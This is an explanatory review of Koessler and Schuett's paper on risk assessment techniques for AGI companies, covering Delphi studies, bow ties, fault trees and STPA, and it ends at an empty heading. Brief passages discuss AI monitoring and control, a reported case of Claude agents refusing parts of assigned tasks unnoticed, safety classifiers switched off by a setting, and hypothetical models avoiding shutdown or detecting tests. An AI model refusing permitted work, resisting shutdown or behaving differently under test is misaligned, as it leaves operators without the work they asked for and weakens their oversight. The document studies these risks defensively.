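# Koessler and Schuett's Review of Risk Assessment Techniques for AGI Companies

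## What the review asked and how it chose ten techniques

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which an organisation works out what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether it can accept the risk. Banks, airlines, nuclear operators and biological laboratories have long used documented techniques for this. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, asked which of those techniques could help companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at many kinds of cognitive task.

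Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Koessler held a 2023 winter fellowship. They published it in July 2023 and addressed it to "AGI companies", their term for companies with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Earlier that year, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Koessler and Schuett wanted the companies to act on that statement, and made the modest request that they look at what other industries already do. They expected risk professionals in those industries to find the techniques obvious.

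Experts on AI governance already agreed that AGI companies should assess risks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AGI companies, universities and civil society in April and May of that year whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 50 (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 48 (94%) agreed that they should do so before training a powerful one. Schuett and colleagues found no public information that any company was assessing risks before training.

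The survey is weaker support for the review than those percentages suggest. The researchers picked the sample themselves, probably favoured people they knew, and leaned towards specialists in AGI safety over people from aviation or nuclear power. The statements were also abstract, so respondents could support "a risk assessment" without endorsing any particular way of doing one. A less quoted result is more relevant to the review. When asked whether companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, the standard corporate system for handling risk, 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents had never come across the concept, which would mean that many of the experts wanted risk assessment without knowing the existing tools.

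### Terms and standards

Koessler and Schuett define a risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur, and a risk source as a cause that, alone or with others, gives rise to a risk. If the risk is that an AI system escapes human control, one source might be the system's ability to deceive the people testing it. A source like this has its own causes, so they often treat risk sources as intermediate risks and assess them separately. They loosely define catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, severe disruption of the social and political order, or human extinction.

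Risk assessment has three steps, which a company might carry out before it trains a new model. In risk identification, its staff ask what could go wrong and what could cause it. They might note, for example, that a terrorist could use the model to make a pathogen. In risk analysis, they try to work out what would have to happen first, which controls (measures that make the event less likely or less harmful) are in place, how likely the event is, and what would follow. In risk evaluation, they compare the result with the level of risk the company is willing to accept. The review mostly leaves aside the next stage, risk treatment, in which the company acts on the risk.

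This three-step process comes from *Risk management* (2018), a 16-page set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), usually cited as ISO 31000. Organisations of any size or sector can use the guidelines but cannot be certified against them, so citing ISO 31000 does not show that a company has passed an outside check. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and had a revision at the committee-draft stage by January 2026.

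The techniques come from a companion volume, *Risk management* (2019), or IEC 31010, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes jointly with ISO. It leaves the general concepts to ISO 31000 and briefly summarizes techniques, with advice on selecting and applying them. Its catalogue has 42 entries in ten groups, from brainstorming to game theory.

### From more than 100 techniques to ten

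Koessler and Schuett started from the IEC catalogue. They then went through guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs, chosen because these industries have a long tradition of risk assessment. They also consulted risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, although the catalogue already contained most of the popular ones.

They excluded a technique on any of four grounds:

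- It covers only risks to the business, whereas a catastrophe would fall on society.
- It neglects events that are improbable but extreme.
- It serves to keep people reliable at routine tasks.
- Engineers developed it to assess the reliability of hardware.

Value at risk, a standard measure in finance, fails on two of these grounds. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose less than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. The figure is the same whether the bank would lose $11 million on the remaining day or collapse entirely, yet extreme losses are what matter for catastrophic risk. A variant, conditional value at risk, fixes this by averaging the losses in the worst cases. Koessler and Schuett still rejected it because it counts only the firm's own financial losses.

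Human reliability analysis is a family of techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes. The analyst breaks an activity into steps, estimates the probability of error at each, and looks for what raises or lowers it. This works best for routine safety-critical tasks that have data available. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to catastrophe if an employee got it wrong.

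Reliability-centred maintenance is a way to decide which equipment to maintain, and how, based on the failures that maintenance could prevent. Koessler and Schuett excluded it because they assumed that broken hardware matters much less than other causes of an AI catastrophe. They excluded several better-known techniques largely for the same reason, including event trees, failure modes analysis and fault tree analysis, which people often wrongly count among the ten.

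An appendix to the review gives reasons for rejecting 35 entries. About 15 of them fall under the four grounds. Koessler and Schuett rejected most of the others because they overlapped with a preferred technique or offered too little structure. In the nominal group technique, for example, participants write down answers separately, discuss them and vote, which resembles the Delphi technique without full anonymity. Koessler and Schuett published no reasons for roughly half of the original pool, so an outsider can only partly check the selection.

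Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett prioritised those that can handle complex interactions between events, since an AI catastrophe would probably involve technical, economic and political causes that affect one another. They also favoured techniques that combine the viewpoints of people with different knowledge, and ones that clarify future developments, because no AI catastrophe has yet happened that could provide data. They mildly preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones because they thought the probabilities of such events were especially hard to estimate. They still thought companies should at least attempt quantitative estimates, which make concerns concrete and comparable, and they kept some techniques that produce them.

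The review did not always apply its criteria evenly. For instance, it excluded Monte Carlo simulation for neglecting improbable events but kept cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation.

| Step | Technique | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develop several possible futures and search each for risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Trace a risk back to its causes, and to their causes | Recommended |
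| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and find the gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Map how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect expert estimates anonymously and revise them over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
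| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Set out the controls between an undesired event and its causes and consequences | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Find ways in which a whole system of controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Have staff answer standard questions about risk before recurring decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

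Koessler and Schuett state no scoring rule for the grades. Effort explains some of them, since cross-impact analysis and STPA are laborious and get the weakest grade. But a Delphi exercise can take months and gets the strongest. It seems fairest to read the grades, which do not rest on trials at AI companies, as the authors' judgement of what a company should try first.

Nine of the ten techniques appear in the IEC catalogue. Koessler and Schuett added the tenth, STPA, for its treatment of complex interactions. The final list therefore depends little on any single industry, and dropping nuclear power from the search might not have changed it. This weakens an objection to their choice of industries. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are the wrong place to look, because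 a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months.

The commentary's point that many AI risks involve an adversary, such as a malicious user, is more damaging to the review. AI Frontiers recommends cybersecurity as the field to learn from, but Koessler and Schuett left information-security techniques out of scope, including red teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The commentary also supports one of their criteria by observing that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or company, while the worst AI harms would fall on everyone else.

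The authors also left out techniques developed specifically for AI, above all model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They write that the ten techniques are "by no means sufficient" and that companies should also evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. A panel of experts can estimate the odds that a new model will be able to carry out a cyberattack, but someone still has to test the model.

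### The exclusions the authors called provisional

Koessler and Schuett attached conditions to two of their four grounds for excluding techniques. Techniques for human reliability would be worth reconsidering if employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system or its use. The hardware techniques would be worth reconsidering if companies used one AI system to control another, dangerous one, if they built control mechanisms into hardware, or if AI became part of critical infrastructure.

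By 2026 the conditions about oversight largely hold, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accepts that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without a malicious user. It applies this to models under development as well as released ones, and wants safeguards that quickly detect and contain such behaviour. OpenAI monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, operates tools, much as it does for internal use. Anthropic also lists automatic monitoring of internal use among its safeguards in a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, the proposal to treat internal use of a model like an external release got only moderate support in the 2023 expert survey (a mean of 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2).

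People still review alerts from the automated monitors. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months, which went to staff teams. Many came from deliberate tests. That is six or seven alerts a day, and judging them looks much like a routine task.

It is less clear whether a mistake in that task could lead to catastrophe. No real conversation in those five months reached the monitor's highest severity level, and Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. But Koessler and Schuett's condition was that staff oversee a dangerous system, and the hacking abilities OpenAI describes in its models come close to meeting it.

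Oversight has also failed in ordinary ways. Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task and that the human operators noticed only in a manual review three days later, according to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull in August 2026. A larger lapse involved classifiers, AI models that screen another model's traffic for dangerous content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting that Anthropic intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

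Of the three techniques above, human reliability analysis has the strongest case for inclusion, because it deals with errors like missed refusals and misjudged alerts. The lack of data may also be less of a problem than it was, since a company that plants test cases among real alerts can count how many its reviewers miss. The case for reliability-centred maintenance remains weak. One AI system now does keep another in check, as Koessler and Schuett foresaw, but the classifiers stopped because of a software setting, which no maintenance schedule for equipment would have caught. Value at risk remains excluded because the reason for excluding it never depended on how companies supervise their models.

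## Identifying risks and estimating their likelihood

A company has to identify a risk before it can estimate its likelihood. People who only brainstorm tend to list what they already worry about. The most basic remedy is to sort risks into categories, using either a typology, which is based on concepts, or a taxonomy, which is based on data. Koessler and Schuett suggest typologies for AI catastrophes, since none has happened yet, and taxonomies for their sources, since some of these have been recorded.

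A good classification scheme exposes gaps because it has places for risks that nobody has described. One of the review's examples is a grid by Google DeepMind researchers. Its columns are technical reasons why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal: developers rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, the system learned a goal that fitted its training but goes wrong in new situations, or both. Its rows are two routes to disaster, through a system that seeks power or through interactions between several systems. When the researchers sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe into the six cells, two stayed empty because they had found no account in which interacting systems cause a disaster after learning a goal that goes wrong in new situations. Staff can now investigate whether that combination is implausible or has been overlooked.

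The main weakness of a risk typology is that it exposes gaps only along the dimensions its makers chose. Koessler and Schuett therefore want companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk and to revise them every three to six months. Building one takes a lot of work (a Google DeepMind taxonomy of language model risks had 23 authors), and even a carefully built one can be coarse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 24 AI risks condensed from 1,725 in earlier frameworks, and a single entry covered both national autonomous weapons programmes and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools.

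Scenario analysis works forwards from the present. Staff pick a few driving forces (trends or events that could shape the future) and combine them. Two forces with two settings each give four scenarios. For example, a company might choose how strictly governments regulate AI, either strictly or lightly, and whether the best models are open for anyone to download or stay under their developers' control. Staff then write a short story for each combination and search it for risks. Under light regulation with open models, they would have to consider what happens when nobody can withdraw a dangerous model. They can do the same for emergencies, such as someone stealing a model or a test revealing that a model can detect that it is being tested.

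The method offers no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that the scenarios it produces come true. This lack of evidence matters less if the company treats the scenarios as prompts for thinking and watches for signs that one is unfolding.

The fishbone method works backward from an undesired event to its causes. Participants write the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draw a bone for each category of cause, and keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the event is a tyre failure and one category is equipment. One cause in that category is mismatched tyres, which resulted from someone replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

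An AI company could put "the model avoids being shut down during a test" at the head of a fishbone diagram. The bones might be categories of causes, such as the model's abilities, the researchers, and the test procedure. When listing causes under the test procedure, staff might notice that nobody watches the model during shift changes. The exercise is quick, and Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies simply try it. But if participants leave out a category, they miss every cause in it. The diagram also can't show when causes reinforce each other.

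### How events affect one another

Causal mapping deals with that last problem. A group lists events that bear on an issue, clusters them, and draws arrows from each event to those it influences. The arrows can form a loop, which a fishbone diagram does not allow. For example, one company might release a model early, leading its rivals to cut their testing to catch up, and their faster releases might push the first company to hurry again. Staff can then look for the arrow in the loop that is easiest to break. They could also map how dangerous abilities depend on one another, to decide which ones to test for first.

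A causal map normally has no numbers, so it might show that early releases put pressure on rivals' testing but not how much.

Cross-impact analysis adds the numbers. Experts estimate the probability of each event by itself, and then its probability given that each of the other events occurs. These estimates have to fit together. Let A be "a rival releases a comparable model this year" and B be "the company shortens its safety testing". Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.4, and thinks B would have a probability of 0.8 if A happened. Then:

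- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6

So if the expert learns that the company has shortened its testing, the probability that a rival has released a model must be 0.6. An expert who answers 0.3 has contradicted the earlier estimates and needs to change at least one number. Estimates that pass this check are consistent with each other, but they may all still be wrong.

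For ten events, each expert must make ten basic estimates and 90 conditional ones, and a full exercise can take months. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of whether the forecasts are accurate.

Once the matrix is complete, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer uses the estimated probabilities to draw at random, many times, which events occur. The share of runs in which a combination of events appears is an estimate of its probability. Analysts can also change one input, such as the company's own decision to release a model, and see how this affects the scenarios.

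Koessler and Schuett rejected simulation on its own because it neglects extreme events, and they concede that cross-impact analysis, which uses simulation, has the same flaw. In 1,000 runs, a catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000 will most likely never appear. More runs would fix that, so the greater danger seems to be that analysts report only the most common scenarios. A company worried about catastrophe would have to examine the rare ones deliberately.

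### The Delphi technique

All of these numbers have to come from somewhere, and for events without a track record they mostly come from experts. The Delphi technique, one of the three that the review recommends most strongly, is a procedure for collecting expert judgements without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the answer. It originated at RAND, an American research organisation, in the late 1940s. It usually runs as follows:

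1. The organisers write questions about specific events within a set period.
2. They send the questions to a panel, which can have a handful of members or more than a hundred.
3. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
4. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons, or a summary of them, without names.
5. The experts reconsider their answers. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the panel agrees or its members stop changing their minds, typically after two to four rounds in all.

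Before training a model, a company could tell a panel about the planned architecture, data and computing power, and about the dangerous abilities of similar models, then ask which abilities are likely to emerge. Before releasing one, it could ask how competitors would react. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters on that question before it launched GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. But outside experts are useful only if they know enough about the model, and companies may be unwilling to share their most sensitive information even under a non-disclosure agreement.

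The evidence that Delphi improves accuracy is fairly good for short-term questions. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared it with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having any structure. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version differs from the original technique, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get, and thought a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better.

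Koessler and Schuett found only one study of long-term accuracy, a 30-year check of forecasts about the mental health profession in the United States. The panel had correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. Random guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time, but it is a weak baseline. If most of the scenarios were continuations of existing trends, a person who answered "yes" to everything might also have scored well.

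The long-term record is larger and more mixed than the review suggests. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked 31 scenarios that Parente had put to 50 professionals in 1987. The panel was right about 80% of the time but leaned significantly towards predicting things that never happened. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, compared old Japanese Delphi surveys with what followed and found them useful for anticipating the general direction of technology, though more so in some cases than others. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast and found that their predictions had been too optimistic and that many of them had become disillusioned with the project.

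None of this tests whether a panel of experts can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 10% risk, which is much harder than predicting whether ordinary developments in their own profession will happen.

### Delphi studies of AI risk

In March 2025, after the review appeared, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried the technique on AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they looked for a way to turn a model's test scores into a probability of harm. They studied one step of a criminal group's cyberattack on a large company, the creation and deployment of malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step without AI at 25%. The team showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half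 hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The open discussion makes this a modified Delphi, which does not aim for consensus. The results suggested that models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team removed data from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

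The most instructive result is in the raw estimates for the fourth puzzle, where each group moved closer to internal agreement while the two groups moved further apart. One group began with answers from 40% to 60% and ended between 55% and 60%. The other group's two remaining members began at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to about 25. The first group thought a model with such skills would greatly help criminals with limited technical ability, while the second thought real malware development was much messier than a puzzle. Both had received the same information, so at least one group had converged on a wrong answer. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported a consensus without being able to tell how much it depended on who was in the group.

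Nine months later, much of the same team modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, each as a whole attack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In each model, the expected yearly damage is roughly the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach, which combines scenario building with numerical estimates.

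Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on small firms, because collecting the estimates took so much work. The model has ten factors, and the team wanted a value for each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give up to 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a rationale. Experts then repeated the whole process after a workshop. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. To reduce the work, the team skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

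The experts agreed reasonably well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no upper limit. The model multiplies its factors, so if four of them are each twice as high as they should be, the final figure is 16 times too high. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this approach, also objected that the factors depend on one another, since a very profitable attack will attract many more attackers. The reader thought asking experts directly about the damage would be more informative. That would avoid the multiplication, but it would also hide which assumption produced the answer.

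For the other eight models, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates could be compared with human ones only for the ransomware attack. There, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' figures for the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but their agreement should count for little because one model played all five, so they are hardly independent. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

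Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round survey between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. For each risk in their area of expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, assuming companies and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

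In these figures, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something intangible like democratic norms. That is a much lower bar than the several million deaths in Koessler and Schuett's definition. Murray and colleagues note that estimates of the damage from cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 18 percentages also cannot simply be combined. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but they overlap, so the same event could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability.

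The panel may also have been more worried than other experts would be. Some participants nominated themselves, and all of them rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a strong record do, which is a reason to follow the review's advice to include such forecasters. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, and an average does not show that disagreement.

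### Can anyone forecast an unprecedented event?

Critics of such exercises argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for something that has never happened. Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, which they can't do with human extinction. A precise-looking number could be worse than none, because managers may treat a guess as a measurement. Koessler and Schuett accept much of this. They warn against taking Delphi results at face value and call likelihoods for the ultimate catastrophes potentially "highly speculative". They reply that attempting numbers still makes concerns concrete and comparable.

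The AI studies support that reply up to a point. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one means 33% and the other 58%. Once the groups in the March 2025 study had written down their numbers, the team could trace the difference to a question researchers can investigate: how far skill at hacking puzzles carries over to real attacks. Estimates can help in this way even if neither number is right. This justifies using them to find disagreements and decide what to study next, but not to declare a model safe because a panel's average was low.

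Breaking a catastrophe into steps also helps, because some of the steps have precedents. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* draws on past attacks by destructive, self-spreading software, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, and on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. Forecasts about other steps can soon be checked. If a panel of experts predicts before training whether a model will be able to find a certain kind of software flaw, the company can test the finished model and score each expert. After several models, the company would know whose forecasts of capabilities deserve more weight, though it would still have no such record for forecasts of catastrophe.

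## Checking whether safeguards would work: bow ties, fault trees and system-theoretic analysis

An expert who estimates how likely a model is to help a criminal is partly judging how well the company's safeguards will work. Koessler and Schuett recommend examining those safeguards directly with bow tie analysis, which is quick, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is laborious.

### Bow ties

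A bow tie is a diagram with an undesired event at its centre, causes on the left and consequences on the right. Between the causes and the event, staff write preventive controls, which should stop the event from happening. Between the event and its consequences, they write reactive controls, which should limit the damage.

One of the review's examples concerns customers who use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. Each customer has a key that identifies them, and the company caps how many requests they can make. The undesired event is that users exceed the cap. With each preventive control next to the cause it best addresses, the bow tie looks like this:

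| Causes | Preventive controls | Central event | Reactive controls | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users open several accounts | Caps per internet address | | Automatic alerts for unusual use | |
| Users steal other people's keys | Stronger authentication | **Users exceed the usage limits** | Staff review of how customers use the model | Users train another model on a large number of outputs |
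| Users run one key on many devices at once | Limits on devices per key | | Suspension of accounts | |

The diagram shows that all three reactive controls can stop further copying, but none can recover the outputs users already have. A company worried about this consequence would have to rely mainly on the controls on the left side of the diagram, or make its alerts very fast.

More elaborate bow ties include "escalation factors", conditions that weaken a control. For example, outdated software might weaken the authentication, and scheduled updates would deal with that. Staff can also add the ongoing work that keeps all the controls effective, such as training, maintenance and audits.

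Koessler and Schuett think companies should simply try bow tie analysis. They warn that it often records what people already know instead of producing new knowledge, and that a company has to guard some of its bow ties closely because they would help an attacker find weaknesses.

### Fault trees and event trees

The left half of a bow tie is a simplified fault tree. A fault tree starts from an undesired "top event" and works backwards to its causes, connecting them with logical gates. An AND gate means all the causes must occur to produce the event, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

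The right half resembles an event tree, which works forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that begins when a company releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and whether undetected attacks compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

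Nuclear engineers use event trees and fault trees together. An event tree sets out what could follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and fault trees give the probability that each safety system along the way fails.

The arithmetic is simple, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose smoke from an aircraft battery stays on board if the battery malfunctions (A) and either the ventilation valves do not open (B) or the fans do not run (C). Let the probabilities be 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which are far higher than an airline would tolerate but easy to work with. If the three events are independent, then:

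- P(B or C) = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28
- P(top event) = P(A) × P(B or C) = 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028

The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. Here they are A with B (probability 0.02) and A with C (probability 0.01). Improving the valves would therefore help more than improving the fans.

If a battery malfunction also cuts the power to the valves, A never occurs without B, so the probability of the top event equals the probability of A, which is 0.1. That is more than three and a half times the first answer, even though the probabilities of A, B and C have not changed. The correct formula is P(A) × P(B or C, given A). The first calculation used 0.28 for the second factor, but its value in this case is 1.

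*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar failure on a real aircraft. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but when one did, the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not open. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

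AI safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. For example, one setting disabled both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An analyst who had multiplied the probabilities of losing each would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

Analysts who know about a shared cause can add it to the tree as an event that feeds both branches. Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers on fault trees covers methods for handling such causes and extensions such as dynamic fault trees, which can represent the order in which things fail. These techniques can't account for a dependence that nobody has noticed.

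The review leaves out a third well-known technique, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts divide a system into components and ask how each could fail, why, and what would follow. They often score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Because they consider one failure at a time, they can miss combinations that a fault tree would show.

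NASA once preferred FMEA for a bad reason. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more quantitative risk analysis. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry had begun to adopt probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its own *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, after a review group had urged it to use fault and event trees more widely. An AI company that gets an unwelcome risk estimate before a launch will be tempted to do as NASA did, which is relevant when anyone argues that it is too early to quantify risk.

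### System-theoretic process analysis

Fault trees and FMEA usually start from something that fails. STPA treats safety as a control problem, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Before the systems that slow the aircraft could operate, its software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground: 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear leg, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrusters nine seconds late, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. In slides on the accident, Thomas (2018) stresses that the software operated exactly as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight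 threshold to two tons.

Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the standard guide to STPA, use aircraft braking to teach the method. It has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** Analysts list losses that nobody would accept, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They then list hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: the aircraft must keep a safe distance from other objects. From this, analysts derive more specific constraints, such as a minimum rate of slowing within a set time after landing.
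2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight crew sets an electronic brake control unit, which operates the hydraulic brakes, and the crew can also brake manually. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. To brake automatically on landing, for instance, the control unit needs a signal that there is weight on the wheels.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it never came, came in the wrong circumstances, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon or went on too long. One unsafe action is that the crew does not brake manually during a landing when the automatic brakes are providing too little braking or none.
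4. **Look for the causes.** Faulty parts are one possibility, but so are missing feedback and bad design. For example, the measured wheel speed may drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working, which gives the automatic controllers false information about the aircraft's movement.

Hazards have to be things the designers can control. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind that carries it towards a city is not.

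The control structure is useful because it makes analysts ask what information each controller acts on. In the Warsaw case, they would have had to ask when an aircraft might be on the ground without its sensors detecting it, and a wet runway is a fairly obvious answer. An analyst could include the same problem in a fault tree, but drawing the tree would not have prompted them to look for it.

Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies use STPA before training a new model. The loss to prevent would be the model escaping human control. The diagram would show engineers, researchers and managers as controllers, with shutting the model down as one of their control actions. Model evaluations during training would provide feedback. But STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and there is no standard way to use it. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to start with bow ties and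 keep STPA for complex issues.

### Does STPA find more causes?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, including fault trees, event trees and FMEA, their method, STPA, found all the causes that the older techniques found and many more, often involving software. They add that it took much less time and money. The only evidence their handbook refers to is presentations at STPA workshops, where presenters are probably more likely to report the method's successes. Better evidence may exist, since the handbook is a practical guide that deliberately leaves out most references.

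Some other researchers have found STPA useful. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems, reports that in some systems STPA found faults that traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask how each function of a system could go wrong.

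But one direct comparison contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. STPA found 22 hazards, 11 of which FMEA missed, and FMEA found 21, eight of which STPA missed. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as delayed signals. There was almost no difference in the software hazards the two methods found, although STPA should have an advantage with software.

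The study is small, and a different person applied each method, so the eight missing hazards may reflect the analyst more than the technique. The team also deliberately chose a simple system, where the strengths of a method designed for complex systems would be hard to see. Still, the result fits a doubt that Koessler and Schuett take from a risk assessment textbook by Rausand and Haugen, that STPA may find different causes rather than simply more of them. If so, a company that replaced its older methods with STPA would miss some of the causes those methods find.

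### The dispute over trees

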